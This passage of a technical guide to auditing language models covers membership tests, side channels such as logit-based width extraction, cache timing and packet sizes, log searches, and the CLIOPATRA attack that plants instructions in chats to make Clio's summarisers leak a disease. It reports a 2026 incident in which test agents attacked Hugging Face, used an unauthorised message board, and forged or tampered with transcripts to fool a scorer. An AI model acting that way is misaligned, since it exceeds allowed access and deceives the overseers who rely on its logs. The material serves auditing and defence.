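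The test's design is the better argument for a 1% error rate, but that argument holds only if the alternatives are generated correctly. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately used the wrong letter case, the test produced false positives. An auditor should therefore run it on identifiers that the model can't have seen, from the same kind of source. This seems especially important for Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With the largest Pythia model, no individual score had an AUC above 0.51 on the Stack Exchange training data, but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001. The main results don't include a test on non-member data from Stack Exchange alone.

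The identifiers must also be specific to the dataset. The hash of a popular program may appear on thousands of sites, so a model could have learned it from another source. Many datasets, such as collections of novels, contain few or no random strings. To test for a set of maths problems, Rossi and colleagues created alternatives by changing the numbers in each problem and recalculating the answer. With 100 problems, the test gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ on a model fine-tuned on them. This adaptation needs more care, because people who write maths problems don't choose numbers at random.

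### Correcting for a mismatched comparison group

If no random strings are available, an analyst can estimate how different the two groups are and allow for the difference. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate cause from coincidence. The method measures how much a model leaks about membership in general. It needs some known members and some known non-members, so it can't settle whether a disputed document was in the training data.

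The analyst first trains a classifier, without using the target model, to estimate each record's propensity score π. This is the probability that a record in the audit is a member, given only its content. The audit then randomly discards some of the membership test's guesses, and keeps each one with probability

b = min(π, 1 − π) / max(π, 1 − π)

If a record has π = 0.5, its content doesn't indicate whether it was used in training, so the audit always keeps the guess. At π = 0.8, it keeps a quarter of the guesses, and at π = 0.99, about 1%. An audit of 1,000 records, all with π = 0.8, would have an effective size of 250.

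The result is a lower bound on μ, a leakage measure that compares distinguishing a model trained with a record from one trained without it to distinguishing two normal distributions whose means are μ standard deviations apart. Cebere and colleagues audited a small GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned for 150 passes over Wikipedia text, using computer-generated text as non-members. A classifier without access to the model could partly separate the real text from the generated text, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68. The bound was 1.856 without the correction and 0.670 to 0.758 with it, depending on how they estimated the propensities. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best test would find 32% of members if μ were 1.856, but only 5% if μ were 0.670.

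The bounds have a nominal confidence level of 95%. That level is only approximate when the analyst has to estimate the propensities, and it does not hold if the classifier misses a real difference between the groups. Overstating the difference is safer, because it only makes the bounds lower.

The groups must also overlap. When Cebere and colleagues compared Enron emails with emails from a spam-filter test collection, the classifier reached an AUC of about 0.98 and the corrected bound fell to zero. An earlier extraction study had used the same pair to check for chance matches. The pair is reasonable for that purpose, but comparing the two collections can't separate the effect of training from their many other differences.

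Even an official test set may not be a fair comparison. In iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, a classifier separated the training images from a supposedly matching test set with an AUC of up to 0.847. The collection also contains sequences of nearly identical frames. If some frames of a sequence are members and others are non-members, a model that has memorised the sequence scores well on both, and the audit can miss the leak. The hospital should therefore withhold all of a patient's letters together rather than choose individual letters.

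### Pooling weak evidence over a collection

Training can affect scores too little to detect from one document but enough to detect across many. Suppose it raises a document's score by 0.3 standard deviations on average. The average of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so the shift is three standard errors. Pooling strengthens a bias just as much. If 100 documents score 0.3 standard deviations higher because of their style, the result will look the same even if none were used in training.

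Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, build a test of this kind. They divide each document into chunks, combine several membership scores for each chunk, and merge the chunks into a document score that a few strong passages can raise. A document's p-value comes from its rank among known non-members:

p = (1 + non-members scoring at least as high) / (1 + all non-members)

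With 99 non-members, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A separate test compares the scores of the whole collection with those of the non-members, randomly reshuffling the two groups to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance.

To identify individual documents, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flagged documents that are flagged wrongly. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank r at which the p-value is at most rq/m, where q is the allowed share, and flags the documents up to that rank. With four documents and q = 10%, the limits are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.04, 0.20 and 0.60, the procedure flags the first two documents.

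The table shows results for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of them members. The collection test had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, and q was 10%.

| Documents | Model | AUC per document | Collections detected | Members named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pythia-6.9B, pretraining | 0.755 | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text | Pythia-2.8B, ten passes of fine-tuning | 0.848 | 97% to 100% | under a third |
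| Medical questions and answers | Llama-3.2-3B, two passes of fine-tuning | 0.970 | 100% | about 75% |

A publisher could therefore have good evidence that a developer had used some of its papers, but be unable to identify most of them. When only 10% of the synthetic texts in a collection were in the training data, the collection test detected 9% to 26% of such collections, so a negative result does little to rule out light use of a collection.

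The error guarantees hold only if the known non-members are exchangeable with the non-members in the collection and the analyst fixes the scoring method in advance. Niu and colleagues prove that the limits on the error rates rise by at most δ if the real joint distribution of scores and an exchangeable one assign every event probabilities within δ of each other. An analyst usually can't measure δ. In the medical data, giving the comparison group too many long answers pushed the share of false accusations above 10% in small collections with few members.

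The method also needs some documents with known membership to fit the combined score, and an outsider may have to get these documents from the developer. Using them partly explains why the AUC for scientific papers is so much higher than in the tests by Duan and colleagues. The scientific papers were also tested on much longer text, with eight chunks of 1,024 tokens instead of at most 200 words.

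### Judging a published membership claim

A reader can check a claim with these questions:

1. Is it about one document, a collection, or a test's average performance? Evidence for one of these isn't enough for another.
2. How do the researchers know which items were members? A record of the training files is reliable, while a publication date only shows that membership was possible.
3. Did they choose the non-members at random from the same source, or make up for the difference in some defensible way?
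4. How well does a classifier without access to the model do on the same items?
5. What share of members does the test find at a false-positive rate of 1% or less, and how many non-members did the researchers use to measure that rate?
6. What would the precision be with a realistic share of members?
7. Did the researchers choose the score and the threshold before testing the disputed data? Someone who tries 20 independent tests at a 5% false-positive rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.
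8. Could the model have learned the text from a copy, a quotation or a near-duplicate?
9. Is the model similar to the one in the claim in size, training data and number of passes?
10. If the result is negative, how often would the test have detected real use?

Ke and colleagues report that their entropy-based test yields improvements of up to 3.5% in average AUC and 5.1% in the average share of members found at a 5% false-positive rate. One of their benchmarks is WikiMIA, so part of the gain there may come from the difference in dates between members and non-members. They also varied the amount of training under controlled conditions, which better tests whether the score responds to membership. But a 5% false-positive rate is too high for accusations when few candidates are members.

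## Analysing probabilities, timing and packet sizes

Membership tests use a model's token probabilities as evidence of whether particular texts were in its training data. These probabilities can also reveal the size of part of the model. Response times and the sizes of encrypted packets can reveal what other people have asked the model. Security researchers call such unintended sources of information side channels.

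### How probabilities reveal a model's width

Before choosing each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. Its last layer multiplies h by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit:

ℓ = Wh

The number d is the model's hidden width. Developers of commercial models often keep it secret because others could use it to roughly estimate the model's size. The hidden width is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens.

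Suppose an analyst collects the logits from n responses and makes each response a column of a table L. Then L = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of L is the number of columns that aren't weighted sums of earlier columns, and it can't exceed d because H has only d rows. If d is 2, for example, the logits of a third response would normally be a weighted sum of the logits of the first two.

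Most services that share scores return log-probabilities instead of logits:

log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The last term is the same for every token in a response, so subtracting the response's average log-probability from each entry removes it. The rank still can't exceed d.

Now take a model with a width of 4,096 and collect 5,000 responses. Normally the first 4,096 columns are independent and the other 904 are combinations of them. A singular value decomposition measures how much the table varies in each of 5,000 independent directions. In exact arithmetic, the last 904 singular values would be zero, but rounding makes them tiny instead. The analyst therefore looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring values. With made-up values, the drop looks like this:

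| Position | Singular value | Ratio to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 4,095 | 0.515 | 1.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.510 | 5,000 |
| 4,097 | 0.000102 | 1.01 |
| 4,098 | 0.000101 | – |

With only 3,000 responses, there would be no drop, and the analyst would learn only that the width is at least 3,000.

### Measuring the width of OpenAI's models in 2024

In early 2024, OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but customers could add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Two research groups independently used this option to recover the rest. A large bias B pushes token i into the top five alongside the usual top token R. If p′ is a probability reported with the bias, then

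ℓᵢ − ℓ_R = log p′ᵢ − log p′_R − B

If B is 100 and the two reported log-probabilities are −1 and −92, the token's original logit is 9 below the top token's. Each query covers four tokens, so 5,000 tokens take 1,250 queries per response. Those 5,000 tokens are enough to find a width of 4,096.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) spent $1 to $2 per model in query fees to find the widths of OpenAI's ada (1,024), babbage (2,048) and babbage-002 (1,536). They also measured the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five results but asked them not to publish the last two.

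Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected nearly 6,000 responses from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096 because developers often choose powers of two, and about 500 corrupted responses would explain the difference. But babbage-002's width isn't a power of two, and 4,608 (nine times 512) lies within the measured range.

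A model update during collection can also produce a false width. Suppose 4,600 of 5,000 responses come from the original model and 400 from an update with a different last layer. The update can add 400 new directions, moving the drop from 4,096 to 4,496. To detect this, the analyst can repeat a few fixed prompts throughout collection and check whether their scores change. Small changes may only mean that the service runs on several machines. Finlayson and colleagues received slightly different scores for identical queries, and told the variants apart by the gap between the scores of two tokens they had left unbiased.

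The measured width can also be too low. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757 because the model effectively uses only that many dimensions. They also showed that a provider could add fake dimensions to make a model look wider.

An auditor can infer little from a model's width alone, even if the width is correct. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, can have many more. The method may be more useful for detecting unannounced updates. Once an auditor has mapped the space that contains a model's outputs, an output outside it suggests that the last layer has changed. This would help an analyst running a weeks-long extraction test on a commercial service.

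After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities isn't enough if customers can still set biases, because an attacker can recover a logit in about 3.7 queries by adjusting the biases until a different token becomes the most likely.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models through workarounds. Approximately low-rank logits are still common, and *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) found them in a wide range of modern models. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that full log-probabilities determine the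 hidden vector up to a linear transformation, so a provider that restored them would expose more than the model's width.

### Testing whether customers share a prompt cache

When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token. Many services cache these results, so the answer to a later prompt with the same beginning starts sooner. If customers share the cache, an unusually fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with that beginning.

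Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, test for this in five steps:

1. From one account, send a prompt of 5,000 random letters between one and 25 times, to get it into the cache.
2. From a second account, send a prompt that shares the first 95% of those letters, and time the first token of the answer.
3. For comparison, time a completely fresh prompt of the same length.
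4. Collect 250 timings of each kind in random order.
5. Compare the two sets with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

The test finds the time limit at which the two sets differ most. If 60% of the repeated prompts and 20% of the fresh ones get an answer within 80 milliseconds, and the gap is no wider at any other limit, the test statistic D is 0.4. With n timings of each kind, the p-value is roughly exp(−nD²). For 250 timings, a gap of 0.06 gives p ≈ 0.41, which is no evidence of caching. The study's cutoff of 10⁻⁸ requires a gap of at least 0.27.

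A positive result can show that colleagues share a cache if the two accounts belong to the same organisation, or that strangers share one if the accounts belong to different organisations.

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, and seven of those shared a cache between unrelated customers for at least one model. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organisation, as documented. At least five providers made changes after private warnings, and OpenAI fixed the affected model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search.

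Network noise and server load can produce a false positive. If an analyst times the fresh prompts during the morning rush and the repeated ones at night, the repeated prompts will probably get faster responses even without a cache. Sending the fresh and repeated prompts in random order prevents this bias.

Load balancing, which spreads requests over several servers, is more likely to hide a shared cache. For OpenAI's search model, the p-value was 0.41 after one priming request, 0.20 after five and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ after 25, probably because each server had its own cache. With ten servers and random routing, for example, the second account has a 10% chance of reaching a server that holds the prompt after one priming request and a 93% chance after 25.

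A timing test that finds no difference is therefore only weak evidence that a system has no cache. DeepSeek had a cache and reported its use in every response, but the timings showed no difference. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the strength of the signal also depends on the length of the shared text, the system's load and the hardware.

A positive result doesn't mean an attacker can read other people's prompts. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts one token at a time but couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own guess enters the cache.

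### Shared caches behind a relay

Some services now report how many tokens of a prompt came from the cache, so an analyst doesn't need to rely on timing. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, used these counts to study relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to model providers. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic's own service separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. But a relay may send many customers' requests through one account, so the provider treats those customers as one.

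Their basic test uses two relay accounts and two long random prompts, P and Q:

| Request | Cached tokens if the accounts share a cache | Cached tokens if no sharing is visible |
|---|---|---|
| First account sends P | 0 | 0 |
| Second account sends P | Many | 0 |
| First account repeats P | Many | Many |
| Second account sends Q | 0 | 0 |

The third request confirms that the provider cached P, and the fourth shows that the service doesn't report cached tokens for every prompt. Without the third request, an analyst could mistake an expired or missing cache entry for proper separation.

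Sun and colleagues found cache sharing on OpenRouter, a large relay that *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) had also examined. The sharing affected 12 of 28 model listings, which carried 33.7% of the eligible traffic. On one route they also recovered eight consecutive positions of a secret they had planted. The secret contained only 16 bits, equivalent to four options at each position, so ordinary prose would be much harder to recover. As a remedy, they propose that relays give each customer a separate cache label. Keeping the cache shared for public instructions and separate for private text raised costs by an estimated 1.7% to 2.5%.

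### Reading topics from encrypted packets

Chatbots usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but not its length, because an encrypted message is normally as long as the original plus a small constant. If the constant is 100 bytes, packets of 103, 106 and 101 bytes contain 3, 6 and 1 bytes of text. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same public Wi-Fi, can record these sizes.

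In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to reconstruct sentences from sequences of token lengths. They report accurately reconstructing 29% of an assistant's responses and inferring the topic of 55%. Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each streamed token.

In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to recognise a topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on packet sizes and arrival times and tested them on held-out versions of the question.

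For 17 of the 28 models, the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, was above 97%. But about half of the recorded conversations were on the target topic, which is far from realistic. The researchers therefore projected the precision for one target conversation in every 10,000 others:

| Model and host | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
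|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The 100% entries are less certain than they look. If r is the recall and f the false-positive rate, the projected precision is r/(r + 10,000f). This formula gives the 10.5% for GPT-4.1 mini if there was one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the Quora set. The 100% entries therefore probably come from tests of that size with no false alarms. By the 3/n rule, the true false-positive rate could still be 0.13%, which would make the precision at 20% recall only about 1.5%. Showing that this precision is at least 50% would take roughly 150,000 unrelated questions without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or also advise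 reading these projections conservatively.

Caching could have produced a false finding. The researchers sent each target question 100 times and most of the others only once, so a classifier might have learned to recognise the faster answers to repeated prompts. To prevent this, they inserted extra spaces at random places to make each query unique. They also shuffled the queries so that a busy network or a model update during collection would affect both groups.

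### What the fixes achieved

McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or didn't reply. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, as Cloudflare had done. The study tested padding on live traffic and simulated two other defences on recorded traffic. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve.

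| Defence | Model and host | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These defences were unusually ineffective for GPT-4o mini. For most of the other models tested, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. Fake packets keep the answer streaming at full speed but typically double or triple the traffic.

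McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably makes the known attacks impractical, but they don't report how it affects precision at 10,000 to 1. The scores are also hard to compare across experiments. The same type of classifier scored 91.3% on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini without padding in the main experiment, but 92.9% with padding in a later one. Only comparisons within a row of the table therefore measure a defence fairly.

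Packet patterns can also reveal which model is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 interactions with ten models on their own server. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy (guessing would score 10%) and the type of prompt, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7% (guessing would score about 17%). But the classifier chose from a known list, and all ten models ran on the same server. On the internet, it could mistake a change of hardware or network route for a change of model.

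The hospital's analyst can run a similar test by recording encrypted traffic from invented questions about HIV and about other subjects. If a classifier can separate the two, the hospital could send each answer in one piece instead of streaming it. That would hide the lengths of individual tokens, but the total length and the waiting time would still be visible, so the analyst should repeat the test after the change.

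## Searching conversation and agent logs

A service's own logs contain the full text of its conversations, whereas an eavesdropper on encrypted traffic can at best guess the topic. Logs of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) also include the commands the agents ran and the results. An analyst can search these logs to find out whether something harmful has already happened.

A log search has six steps:

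1. Define the event, including what doesn't count as one.
2. Filter the whole log with a cheap pattern search. It should let through too much rather than too little, because the later steps never see what it drops.
3. Run a classifier on the hits to discard the obvious false ones.
4. Read the remaining hits by hand, along with a random sample of the discarded ones.
5. Remove duplicates.
6. Count the users affected as well as the messages.

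Suppose the hospital's analyst finds 400 phone numbers in the assistant's answers. Staff had typed 310 of them earlier in the conversation, and 70 came from letters that the person asking was allowed to read. Only the other 20 are disclosures. If one nurse received 15 of those by repeating a question, at most six people saw a number they shouldn't have.

### Real keys in ChatGPT conversations

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) searched for credentials in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The search covered the 82,843 conversations that contained code written by ChatGPT. The table shows how the result changed during the search.

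| Step | What was left | What the number supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | 1,380 conversations | Some text looks like a credential |
| Classifier | 209 conversations | The text looks random, unlike a placeholder |
| Reading by hand | 111 conversations | The conversation contains a real secret |
| Tracing the source | 84 conversations | A user supplied the secret |
| Removing duplicates | 34 keys | This many keys need replacing |

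The pattern search matched 12 times as many conversations as the hand check confirmed. Many of the false hits were placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to fill in.

To remove these, the researchers trained a classifier on 50,000 realistic fake keys and 50,000 placeholders. It sorted 99.7% of similar test strings correctly, but only 111 of the 209 conversations it kept had a real secret, a precision of 53%. Part of the gap may be because the training examples of real keys included file hashes and record identifiers, which often appear in ordinary code and usually aren't secret.

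The recall is unknown because the study doesn't report a check of the 1,171 conversations the classifier discarded. Even if a random sample of 100 contained no real keys, up to 3% of the discarded conversations, or about 35, could still contain one. The pattern search may also have missed keys users pasted without a label such as "SECRET".

Tracing where each secret came from keeps an analyst from mistaking secrets supplied by users for leaks from ChatGPT's training data. In at least 84 of the 111 conversations with real secrets, the user had supplied the secret. The other 27 aren't proven leaks, because the test of how closely each secret matched the user's text could have missed some cases, and ChatGPT may have made up strings in the right format. An analyst interested in memorisation would start with those 27 and look for the same keys in web corpora.

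The 84 conversations contained only 34 distinct keys because some users had pasted the same key and prompt into several conversations. The figure of 84 better measures how often people paste keys, which is about once in every 1,000 conversations with code. Neither figure is a count of users, since one person can have several keys and colleagues can share one.

Deleting a conversation doesn't make a key pasted into it safe again. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent system may copy the key into its conversation history, logs, long-term memory, generated code and error messages. They work for a company that makes a credential vault, so they have an interest in the problem, but an analyst can use their list to decide where else to search.

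People also disclose personal information to chatbots, as Mireshghallah and colleagues studied in public chat logs in 2024. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), WildChat used to contain several sensitive chats that are no longer in the dataset. A search of the current version would therefore undercount what users originally disclosed, so an analyst should record which version of a log each count refers to.

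### Invented package names

Some weaknesses are hard to see in a single conversation. For example, language models sometimes recommend a software package that doesn't exist. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download by name from public collections such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A user who tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error message and loses a few minutes.

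If a model keeps inventing the same package name, an attacker can upload malicious code under that name and wait for the model to recommend it. A name that the model invents only once is of little use to an attacker. Suppose a model gives the invented name in one of every 500 answers to a common question. If 50,000 people ask that question after the attacker has registered the name, about 100 of them will get a recommendation for the malicious package. An analyst who reads one answer has a 0.2% chance of seeing the name, compared with 95% for an analyst who collects 1,500 answers.

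Spracklen and colleagues studied invented packages in 2025. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured them in WildChat by extracting the names of packages imported in the code, removing those that exist, and reviewing the doubtful ones with the help of a model that could search the web. They then gave some of the WildChat prompts to five newer models.

| Code | Distinct names | Invented | Share invented | Invented names seen only once |
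|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, ChatGPT | 1,984 | 285 | 14.4% | 210 |
| JavaScript, ChatGPT | 606 | 21 | 3.5% | 13 |
| Python, newer models | 403 | 47 | 11.7% | Unclear |
| JavaScript, newer models | 325 | 21 | 6.5% | 21 |

ChatGPT repeated 75 of the invented Python names and eight of the invented JavaScript names, and these are the ones an attacker could use. Each occurred fewer than 50 times. The 14.4% is a share of distinct names, not the chance that an answer contains an invented package, because a popular real package may occur in thousands of answers but counts only once.

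The study concludes that newer models invent fewer names, but its figures only weakly support this. The share of invented names fell for Python and rose for JavaScript, and chance could explain either change. The newer models also received only prompts that had led ChatGPT to write vulnerable code. With fewer prompts, the same name is less likely to recur, so it isn't surprising that each invented JavaScript name appeared only once. For Python, the study reports that 132 invented names appeared once, which can't be right if there were only 47 in total.

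When an analyst repeats this measurement, a simple lookup may wrongly count a real package as invented, because the name in the code can differ from the name of the package. For example, Python programs import "cv2" from a package called opencv-python. The lookup will also count an invented name as real if an attacker has already registered it. The analyst should therefore compare the code with a list of packages from the date of the conversation.

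Reading the code by hand is also important here because the risk depends on how the random numbers are used. Ordinary random numbers are fine in a game but unsafe for generating passwords, because an attacker may be able to predict the numbers. Among 3,032 conversations with code that generated random numbers, the researchers found only 17 cases in which a weak generator was a security problem.

### One agent with a third of the matches

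Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, where people can post only through an agent. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of Moltbook posts and comments, up to 5 February 2026, for eight kinds of sensitive or suspicious text. They found 25,376 "potential security issues".

| Kind of text | Matches | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts (an agent's standing instructions) | 6,128 | 2,119 |
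| Environment variables (settings that may include passwords) | 5,818 | 728 |
| Attempts to manipulate other agents | 5,105 | 1,605 |
| IP addresses | 3,521 | 193 |
| Internal web addresses | 3,109 | 282 |
| File paths | 1,036 | 397 |
| API keys | 572 | 101 |
| Hidden instructions | 87 | 58 |

Moltbook had 27,269 agents, so the total averages nearly one match per agent, but a single agent, EmpusaAI, produced 8,118 of the matches. All of these were environment variables, IP addresses or internal web addresses, and they made up 65% of the 12,448 matches in those three categories.

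Zhang and colleagues suggest that a few operators were running automated tools to collect credentials from other agents, but an agent that posts the same harmless message thousands of times would produce a similar count. More than half of the comments on Moltbook were exact copies of templates, and one appeared 10,637 times. Removing duplicates and reading a few dozen of EmpusaAI's messages would probably show which explanation is right.

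The study doesn't report a hand check for any category, so the number of real leaks is unknown. A post that merely mentions a system prompt can count as a match, and one string in the format of an Anthropic API key may be a made-up example. In WildCode, about 8% of the conversations that matched a pattern contained a real secret. At that rate, about 46 of Moltbook's 572 API key matches would be real, but this is only an illustration because the patterns and text differ too much between the two.

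Even a count of agents can be too high, because one person can run many of them. About 14% of Moltbook's agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered versions of the same name or identical posts. Where possible, an analyst should group agents by operator before reporting how many were affected.

### The logs of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes in detail a search through more logs than people could read.

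They had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Each transcript showed one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can help explain how an attack unfolded, but they can't be used to estimate what share of the agents took part, because they leave out those that stayed away. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly joined in. That rate doesn't apply to all agents in the test, because most of the tens of thousands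 that OpenAI had launched never used the board.

To check for missing transcripts, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but contained only a bit over 90% of that activity because some transcripts had gaps. Any analyst with two independent records of the same events can do this kind of recall check. With a sample of 100, up to 3% could be missing even if every message had a match.

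The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand, but the material was often hard to interpret. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. A third described an attempt to slip malicious changes into a Hugging Face project but didn't make clear that the attempt was deceptive.

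GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR didn't notice it lying in the analysis but can't rule out that it did. A model from another company would have avoided this conflict of interest, though it could have made the same kinds of mistake.

The results also depended heavily on definitions. A classifier with narrow criteria found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates of about 50% used looser criteria and included some other ways of cheating the test.

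Some agents went beyond showing interest and deliberately created false log entries, which appear in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one log, the output "SPOOFTEST" follows a command that should print "REAL". All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but their search missed at least one known case, and a more careful forgery would be harder to find. An analyst should therefore compare an agent's log with records the agent can't change, such as those kept by the servers it contacted.

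The report's firmest findings are that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Its account of their motives is more tentative. The agents seemed to want information about how the test would score them more than the answers themselves, and when they discussed falsifying transcripts, they wrote about fooling the automated scorer, not people. This evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, much of which another model selected and summarised. METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

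OpenAI also chose the investigation's period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say the report notes where anything important to their conclusions is missing. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, or how training had led to the behaviour.

### Summaries in place of transcripts

The investigators needed individual transcripts because they were reconstructing one event. A company that only wants to know how people use its assistant can look for common patterns without having its staff read private chats. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose and now calls it Anthropic Insights. As Annamalai and colleagues describe it, Clio has four main steps:

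1. A small model writes a short description of each chat and tries to leave out personal information.
2. A program groups similar descriptions into clusters and drops any cluster below a minimum size, such as 50 chats.
3. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each cluster, based on a sample of its descriptions.
4. Another model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those rated 1 or 2.

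The CLIOPATRA attack tests whether Clio can leak one person's private information. The attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person has discussed with the assistant. He submits 49 chats that mention the person's age, gender and known symptoms and instruct Clio's models to reveal the disease. If Clio groups the person's chat with these 49, the cluster reaches the minimum size of 50 and Clio summarizes it. If no other chat joins the cluster, it is too small and Clio discards it.

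The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical chats as targets, each mixed with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker could read the summaries and knew one symptom, the minimum cluster size, the models in use and a list of 47 possible diseases. The table gives results for four model families, out of 100 targets each. In the last two columns, the attacker answers only if a summary names a disease.

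| Models used in Clio | Targets that joined the planted chats | Correct disease, always guessing | Answers when allowed to decline | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89 | 71 | 65 | 1 |
| Gemma | 46 | 37 | 19 | 0 |
| LLaMA | 52 | 37 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude | 43 | 34 | 17 | 0 |

Without the summaries, a language model guessed the right disease for 22 of the 100 targets. The study's headline figure of 65% comes from the Qwen models, but Anthropic didn't write Clio's instructions for those models, so the Claude result is more relevant to the real system. All 17 answers were correct, although a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to 16%.

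The attack also gets harder as the number of chats grows. With the Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack revealed the disease for 26 targets among 1,000 other chats, eight among 10,000 and two among 100,000. Anthropic designed Clio for millions of chats, and at that scale an attacker would probably fail against most people. But when the attack did work, the attacker could be fairly sure that the answer was right.

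These tests left out the privacy rating in step 4, so the researchers tested it separately. They gave the rating model 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the top rating of 5. The explanations in its output were that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. But an attacker who already knows someone's age, gender and symptoms can recognise that person without a name.

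The attacker was less accurate against URANIA, a similar system with differential privacy. With the Claude models, accuracy fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and to 48% at ε = 25. The formal privacy guarantee is practically worthless at such high values of ε, and URANIA's summaries are also less useful than Clio's.

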